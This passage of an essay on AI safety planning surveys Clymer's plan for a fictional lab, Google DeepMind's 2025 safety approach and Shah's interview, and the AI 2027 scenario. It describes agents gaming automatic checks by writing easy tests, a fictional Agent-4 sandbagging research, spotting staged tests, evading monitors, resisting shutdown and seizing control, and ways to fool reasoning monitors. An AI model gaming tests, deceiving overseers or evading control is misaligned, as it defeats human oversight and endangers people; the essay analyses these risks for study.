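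He planned only as far as three possible outcomes, because after any of them Magma's staff might have little influence left.

- Human researcher obsolescence: Magma builds AIs that take over its development and safety work, and the technical staff can retire. Clymer thought this safe, compared with leaving people in charge, if the AIs were at least as trustworthy and as capable as the people they replaced, including in wisdom.
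- A long coordinated pause: the leading developers stop together, for more than about four months. Clymer preferred this to the alternatives.
- Self-destruction: Magma slows down alone and lets others overtake it. This frees people and computing power for safety, may ease the pressure on the leaders, and gives the world a costly sign that Magma means its warnings. Greenblatt had called the idea self-immolation.

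Clymer also attached numbers to stages along the way. The first dangerous AI adds more than about 0.3 percent to the risk of an extreme catastrophe if Magma does nothing but scale as fast as it can. A "superdangerous" AI adds more than 50 percent under the same condition. AI that can readily automate all software development comes between the two.

### The three priorities

Clymer gave Magma three priorities to pursue until AI makes research on AI software about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. He guessed that this speedup would make overall AI progress about 1.5 times as fast.

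1. Magma should scale aggressively, which means building more capable AI at roughly the maximum speed it can.
2. It should spend most of its safety resources on preparing for future systems, because present ones pose little extreme risk.
3. Most of that preparation should go into raising awareness of the danger, getting ready to obtain safety research from AIs, and developing extreme security.

He chose the items in the third priority by asking how much each measure improves safety for the resources it takes, whether other developers could use it too, and how much it benefits from starting early. He rated defences against other people's rogue AIs lower on the last point, because AIs strong enough to provide those defences could probably work out how to do so when they were needed.

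Raising awareness takes little more than speaking plainly. Clymer thought that within four years developers might build AI that could overpower humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat an 18th-century militia, but no AI company seemed to be saying this clearly.

The case for preparing to use AI researchers is that most of the safety progress on a short timeline might come at the end. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, that period yields 80 months of progress, six years more than normal. Clymer expected Magma to waste much of this progress unless people had already worked out how to judge the quality of an AI's safety research.

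Security work has to start early because some measures, such as protections built into chips, take a long time. Clymer favoured measures that other companies could copy, since thieves will go to whichever company is easiest to steal from. He said he was not a security expert, but the experts he consulted told him that Magma would need to work closely with government agencies, which have long experience of breaking into companies, and that this could not wait until the last minute.

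### Whether Magma should scale first

Clymer admitted that his first priority sounds reckless. He would let Magma devote some resources to safety preparation, but not enough to slow it by more than about 5 percent. Over three years, that comes to less than two months, so even the three-month delay in Hobbhahn's thought experiment would be too long for Clymer's Magma.

Clymer listed four disadvantages of scaling. It may create danger directly, increase competitive pressure, make Magma's warnings less credible, and take computing power and other resources from safety. It also gives Magma better AI workers, more convincing demonstrations of risk, safety research on more relevant models, more money and more influence. He thought the benefits were greater at first because the disadvantages were still small. Early systems were probably not capable of causing an extreme catastrophe, and since there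 was little political will to coordinate, Magma's restraint would not slow anyone else.

Later, each new system is more dangerous and benefits Magma less, because the company can only use as much AI safety work as it can trust. Clymer therefore thought Magma should probably slow down significantly at some point after the threefold speed-up, though he found it hard to say when.

The argument about direct danger is plausible for the systems of early 2025, but the argument about competition is weaker. Even if no rival would copy Magma's restraint, rivals might still respond to its speed by moving faster. They would then all reach dangerous AI sooner, with less time for the slow security work that Clymer also recommended. A commenter on Karnofsky's playbook had guessed that Anthropic's existence brought transformative AI three to five months closer. An effect of that size would shorten a three-year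 preparation period by 8 to 14 percent for every developer.

Clymer's advice works best for a company too small to affect how fast its rivals move. But a small company is also more likely to fall behind, and he advised any company likely to be decisively overtaken to give up the race. If it did, its early scaling would have been worthwhile only for the money, computing power and influence it could then spend on safety.

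Magma also has to notice when its sprint should end. Clymer called the figure of three fairly arbitrary. METR's 2026 figure for Anthropic was 1.97, which may not be comparable with Clymer's 1.5. If it is, a company in Anthropic's position had already passed the point where he stopped recommending maximum speed. Such speed-ups are hard to measure, so Magma could easily miss that point, and it would have a commercial reason to miss it.

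A reader who thought Magma sounded most like Anthropic accepted the general approach, reasoning that a dangerous situation can justify dangerous actions. This reader wanted the pause to come just before AI could automate all development, but did not know how to make that happen.

### How Magma should choose an outcome

Once research has sped up, Clymer's rule depends on whether a pause is possible and whether Magma is falling behind.

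1. If a successful coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it.
2. If a pause is unlikely and nobody is likely to overtake Magma decisively, it should aim to automate its research fully.
3. If a pause is unlikely and a rival probably will overtake it decisively, Magma should self-destruct and spend far more on safety.

He was especially unsure of the last two parts. A company level with the leaders can keep gaining computing power for safety research and still self-destruct later. A company six months behind may have only a few months before the leader's AIs improve themselves beyond anyone's reach, so it should use its influence while it has some. Clymer added that if Magma kept racing, officials might see its warnings as a trick to hold back the leader.

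The rule is incomplete because Clymer did not say how likely a successful pause must be before Magma gives up its place in the race to pursue one. A 15 percent chance, for example, would be both plausible and unlikely.

Clymer's advice that companies behind the leader should self-destruct troubled a commenter, who noticed two contradictory beliefs: that Magma should self-destruct at once even if it was not leading, and that other companies would respond with pity and carry on. If OpenAI, then the leader, announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous and shut down, the commenter saw perhaps a 15 percent chance that the main players would listen. If a company further back did the same, the commenter expected the others to ignore it.

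Another reader replied that Magma should spend all its remaining assets on safety research and lobbying for regulation rather than simply close, since this might greatly increase total spending on safety. Clymer also wanted Magma to turn its chips and staff to safety work. Self-destruction could therefore do some good even if it frightened no one, but it remains doubtful as a signal for the companies most likely to use it.

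A reader also commented on his condition that AIs must be as wise as the people they replace. The reader suggested that AI might automate the measurable parts of research before the parts that need judgement, and wanted Magma to train wise AI advisers in advance to help people through the period in between. The reply was that AIs would take over gradually, first as interns, then as engineers and research managers, and finally as the head of research.

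### The two plans beside the Magma of 2022

Both plans kept Karnofsky's exercise, in which a planner advises a developer in a world much like the present one, but changed most of the developer's circumstances.

| | Magma in 2022 | Hobbhahn's company, 2025 | Clymer's Magma, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of research AI | Within about a year, assumed for the exercise | 2027, as a median forecast | Within three years |
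| Training | Human feedback on diverse tasks | Present methods with much more reinforcement learning | Not specified |
| Time to spare | 6 to 24 months | Three months at most | Little or none, and it may be behind |
| Standard for the AI | Powerful and reliably aligned | Not successfully scheming | As trustworthy and capable as the people it replaces |
| Governments | Partners, with an international agency (IAIA) | Help with security, but no treaty | Help with security, and perhaps regulation |
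| If rivals press on | Use safe AI to contain the danger, with drastic measures as a last resort | Stay in the race and use AI for safety research | Stay in if level, self-destruct if lagging |

Clymer weighed action risk against inaction risk almost as Karnofsky had. Karnofsky's Magma had less need for the option of self-destruction because it could use up its lead first. Neither Clymer nor Hobbhahn included IAIA. Like Bowman, they measured progress by capability, in their case mainly by how much AI could speed up research. Hobbhahn's plan could also use the written reasoning of newer models to supervise them, which Karnofsky could not rely on in 2022.

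Both plans have clear but limited links to the 2022 nearcasts. Hobbhahn cited Karnofsky's list as something to improve on. Clymer reused the name Magma but credited neither Karnofsky nor Cotra. He wrote that he couldn't take credit for any of the ideas, which came from conversations with many people. In a footnote he described *The Checklist* and some OpenAI documents from 2022 as "somewhat plan-like", and he linked to Hobbhahn's post. Hobbhahn had thanked both Clymer and Shlegeris for comments and discussion, and Shlegeris had used the name Magma in his 2023 talk. Clymer could have learned of the nearcasts in several ways, but nothing shows which of his ideas came from them.

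In April 2025 the post *What AI safety plans are there?* tried to collect every written plan for making AGI go well, and listed Hobbhahn's and Clymer's posts alongside Karnofsky's deployment analysis. It defined a plan as a set of steps that would leave people safe if they all worked, and described Google as the only company that had one.

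## 2025: AI companies plan on current training methods

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), its plan for keeping very capable AI safe. Karnofsky had assumed, for the sake of his exercise, that developers would build transformative AI with methods they already used. Shah and his colleagues believed much the same premise, argued for it, and explained what would make them give it up. Rohin Shah, the first author, leads the company's work on AGI safety and alignment.

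Google's plan covers AI that does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. To prevent misuse, Google would test its models for dangerous abilities and keep those abilities away from people who would abuse them. To prevent harm from misaligned AI, it would try to train a model that pursues the intended goals, then guard against the model as if that training had failed. Several of the plan's techniques, such as having AIs point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge, also appear in Karnofsky's advice to Magma.

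Shah and colleagues considered governance at least as important as the technical work but left it outside the paper's scope, including the problem that restraint by other developers may achieve little if one careless developer races ahead. The plan therefore doesn't address the choice between action risk and inaction risk that dominated Karnofsky's deployment advice.

### Five assumptions about how AI will develop

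The authors assume that what they call the current paradigm will continue, meaning that developers will keep adding computing power and data, rely on learning and search to turn these into ability, and find algorithms that use them more efficiently. This assumption is much broader than HFDT, the training method in the 2022 nearcasts. It covers chatbots, models that reason at length and agents that use software tools, so a lot can change while the assumption still holds.

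It could fail if progress stalls, but the paper cites two long trends as evidence against a stall. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. Five more years of both would multiply effective computing power by 4⁵ × 2^7.5, or about 185,000. The paper also cites a study by Sevilla and colleagues of whether a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4's. They examined four possible technical obstacles (electricity, chips, data and the minimum time a network needs to process each batch of data) and concluded that none was likely to prevent such a run.

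The assumption could also fail if a new paradigm replaced the current one. The authors thought this unlikely, since companies have already committed their money and skilled staff to current methods and have little reason to look elsewhere while those methods keep working. They knew of no alternative that was close to competitive. They conceded that rising costs might push developers towards a cheaper approach, and that science has had many sudden shifts.

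If progress stalled, much of Google's safety research would become less relevant, but so would the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm took over, Google would have to rethink many of its plans from the beginning. The assumption therefore does serious harm only in the second case. Making it lets Google keep slower research out of its main plan, including agent foundations (the basic theory of how goal-directed systems reason) and mathematical proofs of safety, though Google still wanted someone to fund that work.

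The plan is more demanding because they assumed that AI will not stop at human ability. In 2024 the best chess program was rated 3643, against a human record of 2882, which implies that it would score about 98.8 percent against the strongest player in history. The authors found no principled reason why more general systems should stop at the human level. Google therefore cannot rely on human judges alone, and the authors expected AI eventually to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety.

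They also assume that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, and they think it plausible that powerful systems will exist by 2030. Some of their evidence comes from Cotra, whose median date for transformative AI moved from 2052 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022, when she gave a 15 percent chance by 2030. Three surveys asked AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers gave this an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 one. The authors conclude that Google needs an "anytime" approach, with measures it could quickly add to the way it already trains models.

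The fourth assumption is that AI might speed up its own development. The paper illustrates this with a standard economic model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort spent improving it. The growth rate of A is θA^(−β)I^λ, where θ is a constant, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β) and progress keeps accelerating if λ/β is greater than 1.

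The best data come from computer chess, where the estimated ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields the median estimate is above 1, but not significantly so. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which exaggerates the acceleration, and it holds the number of chips fixed, which understates it. Economists also disagree widely, and some expect no explosive growth for a century. The paper claimed only that a runaway acceleration was plausible, but on that basis it supported using AI to help with safety research, because people alone might have too little time to respond to new problems.

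The paper's last assumption, approximate continuity, affects the plan most. It holds that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though progress can still be very fast in calendar time if those inputs grow quickly. The plan can tolerate surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. The paper cites researchers who predicted a larger model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. Results on single tasks are more erratic, but the paper identifies only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. Its two examples followed increases in computing power of roughly tenfold or more.

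Karnofsky had thought the outlook would be very bad if AI suddenly surpassed its supervisors. Google's plan assumed that this wouldn't happen, so it didn't have to work for arbitrarily capable AI. Google put off the risks of superintelligence, of AI that edits its own weights, and of goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns and reasons in use. It considered goal drift remote because the models of early 2025 seemed poor at learning new concepts in this way, and it wanted researchers to keep checking whether that was still true. If large surprises became common, Google would need much wider safety margins, and at some point adequate protection would cost too much.

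### How far continuity reaches

Rob Wiblin interviewed Rohin Shah on 4 December 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group. In the interview, *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah spoke for himself and not for Google, and explained how the company uses the continuity assumption. Google sets its thresholds for dangerous abilities with a safety buffer, he said, so if a model scored well below a threshold a month ago, Google can assume that its successor has not jumped past the danger point and need not repeat every test before release.

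He did not extend this reasoning to a model's willingness to do harm. Small changes late in training can greatly alter that willingness, so Google has to test each new model before release if its case for safety depends on the model behaving well. This limit on the assumption is important because the evidence for continuity is about what models can do, and Cotra's warning was mainly about the goals they acquire.

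### Links to the nearcasts and to other companies

The paper cites four works by Cotra and none by Karnofsky. It uses one of the four, the 2022 essay that introduced Alex, to describe how a deceptive model could "play the training game" during tests, which is a documented link to Cotra's account of the danger. The paper defends its assumption that the current paradigm will continue with research on computing trends, and does not credit the nearcasts for it. It also argues that nobody can plan to reduce a risk without some picture of how AI will develop. Karnofsky reasoned similarly, but any planner might, so the similarity does not show that he influenced the paper.

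Shah and colleagues considered their approach most similar to the one in Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), though they put much more emphasis on security, monitoring and preparing models for unfamiliar situations. They contrasted it with OpenAI's *Our Approach to Alignment Research* (2022), which concentrated on automating alignment research, whereas they saw automation as a way to speed up the work rather than the main goal. The difference affects how long each company needs current methods to last. A plan like OpenAI's depends on them lasting until they produce a trustworthy AI researcher, which might then cope with a new paradigm, while Google's depends on them changing only gradually for as long as the plan is in use.

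The companies also built continuity into their safety tests. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic fully assessed a model when it performed four times better than earlier ones on risk-related tests, measured in effective computing power, or after six months of accumulated improvements. OpenAI's April 2025 framework began with automated proxy tests for dangerous abilities and called for closer study of models that scored too high. Both approaches could miss a model built in a new way whose dangerous abilities did not show up in the usual tests. Anthropic rewrote its staged policy in 2026 but still ties safeguards to capabilities.

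### From human approval to readable reasoning

Planners continued to assume current training methods, but those methods had changed. In HFDT, most rewards came from human judges. By 2025, as Karnofsky had expected, companies were using much more reinforcement learning, a lot of it on tasks that a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. Models such as OpenAI's o1 also wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering.

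HFDT had allowed some automatic scoring, so this was partly a change of emphasis, but the easiest way for a model to cheat shifted from fooling a human judge to exploiting an automatic check. For example, an agent that writes both a program and its tests can earn a high reward by writing tests that are easy to pass.

One remedy the Google authors cite is to train the agent on the two steps separately, so that easy tests bring it no reward later. An overseer rewards the tests if they look useful, whatever happens when the program runs. Farquhar and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Google's plan, found that this could prevent such cheating in language-model agents. The method closely resembles the process-based training that Karnofsky suggested to Magma. A simple version, however, might produce agents that cannot plan far ahead.

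Hobbhahn, who also assumed that no new paradigm would appear, had made models' written reasoning central to his plan three months earlier. The Google paper cites evidence of its value from OpenAI experiments in which agents that cheated often wrote openly about it. A monitor that read their reasoning was significantly better at catching them than one that saw only their actions.

Google gave readable reasoning a smaller role than Hobbhahn had, treating it as one of several design choices that could strengthen other safeguards. The company shared his concern about whether the text is faithful, and added that nobody knew whether more reinforcement learning would make it more or less faithful.

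Like Karnofsky, they saw a case for keeping some inspection methods out of training. Penalising a model for what a monitor reads might teach it to hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

AI models' reasoning may stop being readable before current training methods are replaced. According to a reader who summarised the interview, Shah expected people to be able to monitor it for about four more years. That would be until around the end of 2029, close to the date by which his team found powerful AI plausible.

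Advice based on current methods can also become outdated even when the methods barely change. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people had liked the idea of adding more alignment research to models' training text because this might make the models better at such research. By late 2025 the common view was almost the opposite. One reason, explained in the Google paper, is that a model trained on many predictions of AI turning against people may learn to act that way. Removing such text could make the model worse at alignment research, so the paper suggests training a separate version for that work, under stricter safeguards.

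Shah concluded that companies should not commit to particular safety measures years in advance. He preferred outside auditors who know a company's practices in detail. This approach fits a plan that Google expects to revise regularly, but it also means that outsiders cannot hold the company to any particular version.

### Whether the safety work will carry over

The argument for planning on current methods is mainly practical. Researchers can test safeguards only on systems that exist, and if powerful AI might arrive by 2030, a safeguard that needs ten years of theory could come too late. If progress is continuous, each generation of models gives Google a chance to find mistakes before the next generation makes them more serious. Shah said that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead and tries to prepare for the problems that coming models might bring. If the team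 is not ready, Google might slow down, pause or turn to governments.

A reader of the interview objected that this might be preparation for the wrong systems. Today's language models may be limited in ways that make them easy to align. If AI must think in a fundamentally different way before it can transform the world, the serious problems may appear only after that change, and most current safety work might not apply to them.

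Shah accepts part of this. He told Wiblin that the good behaviour of present models was not much evidence about future ones, because the problems that first worried him had hardly arisen yet. For instance, people can still follow most of what a model argues. He also accepted a version of the King Lear problem, since safety techniques must at some point carry over from AI too weak to seize power to AI that could do so.

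He replies that researchers can already work on early versions of the hard problems. They can practise supervising work that is difficult to check, and try to understand what happens inside a network. Another reader defended him by pointing to his planning horizon, arguing that Google does not need to know today how to align a superintelligence as long as it notices each new problem in time.

That defence is weakest if AI research accelerates. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-month plan would have to cover as much development as 30 months did before. Google could then rely on continuity only if its safety research sped up by about as much, which Shah expects but nobody has yet shown.

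Shah also used the details of current training to answer Cotra. He agreed that flawed rewards could easily teach a model to deceive people, but he expected companies to use reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month at most, not a year. The most natural lesson for a model would then be to cheat for a high score within that time, which would not require taking over the world. He thought short-term cheating might grow into long-term ambition, but did not expect it by default. His argument is weaker if companies train models on much longer tasks, and it depends on a question about how models generalise that experiments have not settled.

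The worry that safety work may not carry over to new training methods applies less to safeguards outside the model. A limit on which files an agent can open works regardless of how the agent was trained, though a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning still depends on current methods. Google DeepMind expanded its outside safeguards in June 2026 with its AI Control Roadmap. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), the roadmap keeps alignment as a key part of safety but accepts that it may never be fully solved. The roadmap treats AI agents as possible rogue insiders and borrows from the methods that companies use against disloyal employees. The 2025 plan had already taken this view of misaligned AI, and the roadmap builds on it.

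The roadmap is also connected to the nearcasts through Buck Shlegeris, whom Google DeepMind (2026) thanked. The company more likely thanked him for his group's work on AI control than for anything he took from Karnofsky.

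## AI 2027 and the written scenario

Google's planners argued for a few general assumptions without committing to a particular course of events. Other writers described one possible future month by month, with named companies, dates and quantities. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes how an American company called OpenBrain might build superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

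### An older line of scenarios, and the people who joined it

Kokotajlo had already written such a scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, before the nearcasts. He and his later co-authors say he got many things wrong in it but foresaw $100 million training runs, sweeping export controls on AI chips, and models that reason step by step. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that a reader who missed the date might take Kokotajlo's post for a slightly garbled history of the four years after it was written.

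Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story to AGI and beyond. In the introduction that Manuel copied, he admits that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. Alexander adds that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post, which limited what he could say publicly about the future. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after a widely reported dispute and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

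By then he had at least one connection with the nearcasts, since he had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's deployment analysis in 2022. Eli Lifland had a closer one, because he and Charlotte Siegmann wrote the long reply in which he gave Magma a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In early 2024 Lifland wrote the first draft of what became *AI 2027*, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them in mid-2024, Romeo Dean worked on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

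Two of the main authors therefore knew Karnofsky's work before they began, but that does not show that they took their method from him. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland talked for more than two and a half hours about the scenario and its origins without mentioning Karnofsky or nearcasting. AI 2027 has a clearer link to Cotra. It suggests that one of OpenBrain's models is arguably "playing the training game", and it defines the phrase almost exactly as she did in 2022.

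### OpenBrain and its models

Kokotajlo and his colleagues invented a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and they put its competitors three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next.

AI 2027 expresses this speed-up as a progress multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress. Growth in computing power accounts for the rest and continues at its usual rate. A multiplier of m therefore makes AI overall advance roughly (m + 1)/2 times as fast, so a tenfold multiplier makes it advance about 5.5 times as fast.

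| Date in the story | Best model | Multiplier | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | OpenBrain releases it after rivals catch up with the previous model |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Tests suggest that it could survive and copy itself if it escaped |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | It codes better than the best engineers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
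| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | It is better at AI research than any person, and it works against OpenBrain |

China enters the race in mid 2026, when its government begins to merge the country's AI research around a fictional company called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. They use an insider's credentials to copy the model in small pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain had reached only SL3 on RAND's security scale, one level below Hobbhahn's minimum. America retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and by August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain.

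Until March 2027, OpenBrain trains its models much as Cotra's Magma trained Alex. Its automated researchers then change the method so that a model can pass its internal state from one step of thought to the next without putting it into words, and people can no longer read its reasoning. AI 2027 says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the outlook will be better. In the scenario, the assumption that current methods will continue fails because those methods make it possible to automate research, and the automated researchers then change the methods.

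OpenBrain's safety work resembles what Cotra called a naive effort. When staff catch a model lying or inventing data, they train against the behaviour, and the incidents become rarer. OpenBrain can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Karnofsky's 2023 story about careless companies centres on the same ambiguity.

Agent-4's goals come from its training, which mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Agent-3 supervises it but cannot follow its reasoning, and Agent-4 recognises Agent-3's staged tests because they are much simpler than real work. OpenBrain thus breaks Karnofsky's rule against holding an untrusted system far stronger than the trusted ones. It also lets Agent-4 run the company's cybersecurity.

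The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Its copies do some alignment research better when researchers add random noise to their workings, as if they had been putting some effort into doing it badly. Probes that read a model's internal state also detect thoughts of deception and takeover when the work doesn't call for them, though such probes give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but a pause might give China the lead.

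In AI 2027, an employee resigns and leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to keep racing or slow down. The committee faces the same choice between action risk and inaction risk as Magma, but with a lead of a couple of months instead of Magma's 6 to 24.

### Two endings

If the committee votes to race, Agent-4 stays in use and builds a successor that serves Agent-4's own goals. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best person at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027. Managers and officials then let it make more and more decisions because its decisions are better than theirs. According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the ending, the remaining opponents lose credibility and the government becomes very unlikely to turn the system off. Robots build factories that build more robots. America and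 China agree to run a single joint AI, without knowing that both sides' systems are misaligned. In 2030 the joint AI releases a biological weapon that kills nearly everyone.

Agent-4 never tries to escape onto the internet, the route to takeover that Karnofsky had described in 2022. Lifland thought that an escaped AI would have too little computing power to keep up with the AIs still inside the companies, and that it might alert people to the danger. An AI that stays and seems trustworthy can gain control of the company and then of the government. He thought escape made the most sense for an AI that cannot pass on its goals to its successor and so has little to lose. If he is right, security against outsiders is a weaker defence than it was in Magma's plan, because the most dangerous system would not try to leave.

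In February 2025, within weeks of his plan for Magma, Joshua Clymer published *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a story about a more violent takeover involving a fictional developer called OpenEye. As Lifland recalled it, the AI spreads a deadly disease and gives the vaccine only to countries that agree to help. It can therefore act before it has robots to replace human labour, because the survivors work for it. Clymer had now written both advice for a responsible company and a story about losing control, as Karnofsky had done between August 2022 and January 2023.

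In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the American government pools the leading projects' computing power and brings in outside overseers. OpenBrain moves to a safer way of building AI. It has only a few months to test its new systems and cannot be sure they are aligned, but they turn out to be. America then makes a similar deal with China, whose AI is still misaligned. Lifland said that humanity "barely got by" in this version, and that it might still leave very few people with a great deal of power.

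The authors had hoped to write a more robust happy ending, in which alignment takes longer than two or three months to solve. Lifland said that they tried for some time but could not make the international politics believable. Karnofsky didn't face this problem because he assumed Magma's lead. Their failure doesn't prove that a longer delay is impossible, but it does show how much Magma's plan depends on the months that Karnofsky assumed.

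### How the authors worked

Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid 2025, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and started again. They drew on trends in computing power and AI performance, about 25 tabletop exercises, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI, and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first and later added the hopeful one as a branch from roughly the same premises.

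They also published forecasts to support the story, including one of how quickly AI would improve once it could do all the coding. For each stage, they estimated how long people alone would need and divided that by the speed-up from AI. They estimated that people would need about 3.5 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If the speed-up rises exponentially from 5 to 25 during this stage, the stage takes 3.5 × (1/5 − 1/25)/ln 5, or about 0.35 years. That is roughly four months, close to the five months in the story.

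According to Lifland, the estimates of computing power came early and went straight into the story, while the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came late. These forecasts influenced the spacing of some milestones but mostly explained what the authors already thought. The year 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and moving the whole plot by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The forecasts are therefore weak independent evidence for the scenario's date, and an error in them does not refute the scenario.

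### A forecast where Karnofsky gave advice

Like the 2022 nearcasts, AI 2027 has an invented leading company, starts from current methods, and follows the company's decisions in order. Karnofsky assumed that transformative AI would arrive soon so that he could work out what his invented company, Magma, ought to do. Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead wanted to predict what would happen, and wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation". So Magma is careful because Karnofsky wants it to be, while OpenBrain is about as careful as Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected a real company to be.

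A forecast also needs more actors. Karnofsky could leave Magma's competitors vague and treat its partner agency, IAIA, as well-meaning. In *AI 2027*, the President hesitates to nationalise OpenBrain, trailing companies lobby for rules to slow it down, and China considers whether to steal one model or wait for a better one. The AIs also become actors, with plans that nobody gave them.

Like Karnofsky's Magma, OpenBrain leads American AI alone. Karnofsky had chosen a single company for convenience. Lifland said that OpenAI probably led when his team began in early 2024, and that by the time the race tightened it was hard to change the plot. He thought the team could have foreseen a closer race. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), written by Steven Veld, a trainee researcher whom the group supervised, OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind.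 Lifland expected such a race to make cooperation between companies harder, though it might also keep any one of them from gaining too much power.

The most visible difference is the amount of detail. Karnofsky gave Magma a rough lead time and few other figures. *AI 2027* specifies that OpenBrain has 20 percent of the world's computing power for AI in August 2027 against DeepCent's 10 percent, and that 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed. The scenario includes these figures so that readers can later check who was right, and it compares the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan.

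Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland recalled giving only a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI acquires. He also pointed out that a writer who chooses the most likely event at every step will leave out extraordinary events, even when at least one is likely over the whole period. If such an event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63 percent. The authors tried to avoid a story that was too calm, and Lifland thought they should have gone further.

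The scenario is vaguest about alignment. In 2022 Lifland gave a number for Magma's chances, but four years later he said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. The team modeled coding and research speed but had no comparable model of alignment. They discussed the AI's goals at a whiteboard, listed several possibilities and chose one. Both endings depend on whether Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain, so the team did the least calculation for its most important prediction.

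### The argument over the timeline

Critics focused on the date. The forecast relied on METR's time horizon, the length of coding tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In the scenario, the horizon starts at 30 minutes and first doubles in four months, and each later doubling takes 15 percent less time than the one before. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder when AI succeeds at 80 percent of tasks that take a person a little over a year.

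A small change in the 15 percent figure changes the date substantially. Twelve doublings extend a 30-minute horizon to 2,048 hours, about a working year. At the scenario's pace, they take 4 × (1 − 0.85¹²)/(1 − 0.85), or about 23 months. They take about 29 months if each doubling is only 10 percent shorter than the last, and 48 if every doubling takes four months. At the scenario's pace, the horizon would also become infinite after about 27 months.

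Lifland gave two reasons for the accelerating curve. An AI that beats the best experts at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards at some point. A system that can handle a 100-year project also probably needs few new skills to handle a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many. These reasons make eventual acceleration plausible but don't establish when it would happen. In the interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a curve that reaches infinity in 2045. Lifland replied that this was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on a trend to extrapolate. In the forecast published with the scenario, he had given 45 percent to an accelerating curve, 45 percent to a steady exponential and 10 percent to something slower.

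The clearest mistake was the original model's assumption that if AI made researchers twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast. This ignored diminishing returns, which arise because each improvement uses up some of the easy discoveries. Lifland gave the extreme example of an AI that could speed up today's research a million times but would achieve very little if algorithms were already close to their limit. He credited Peter Johnson with first pointing him to problems in the model, and said that a later critique by the writer titotal also made good points, which led to changes. He rejected titotal's broader argument that exercises like this have little value.

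At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, in large part because it predicted less help from AI before that point. To judge whether progress then keeps accelerating, it uses a test like the one in Google's plan, in which the gain in research effort comes mainly from AIs that choose better experiments.

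Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about imminent AGI, took the longer forecasts as proof that AI 2027 had failed. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeated his view that the report was fiction, not science, and complained that Vice President Vance and others had taken it seriously. The authors answered part of this in a note added in November 2025. They explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians, the dates with even odds on either side, were later. They had mentioned this distinction from the start, and Alexander had suggested at the launch that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Lifland accepted that the title had encouraged people to focus on the year.

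### How the forecasts moved

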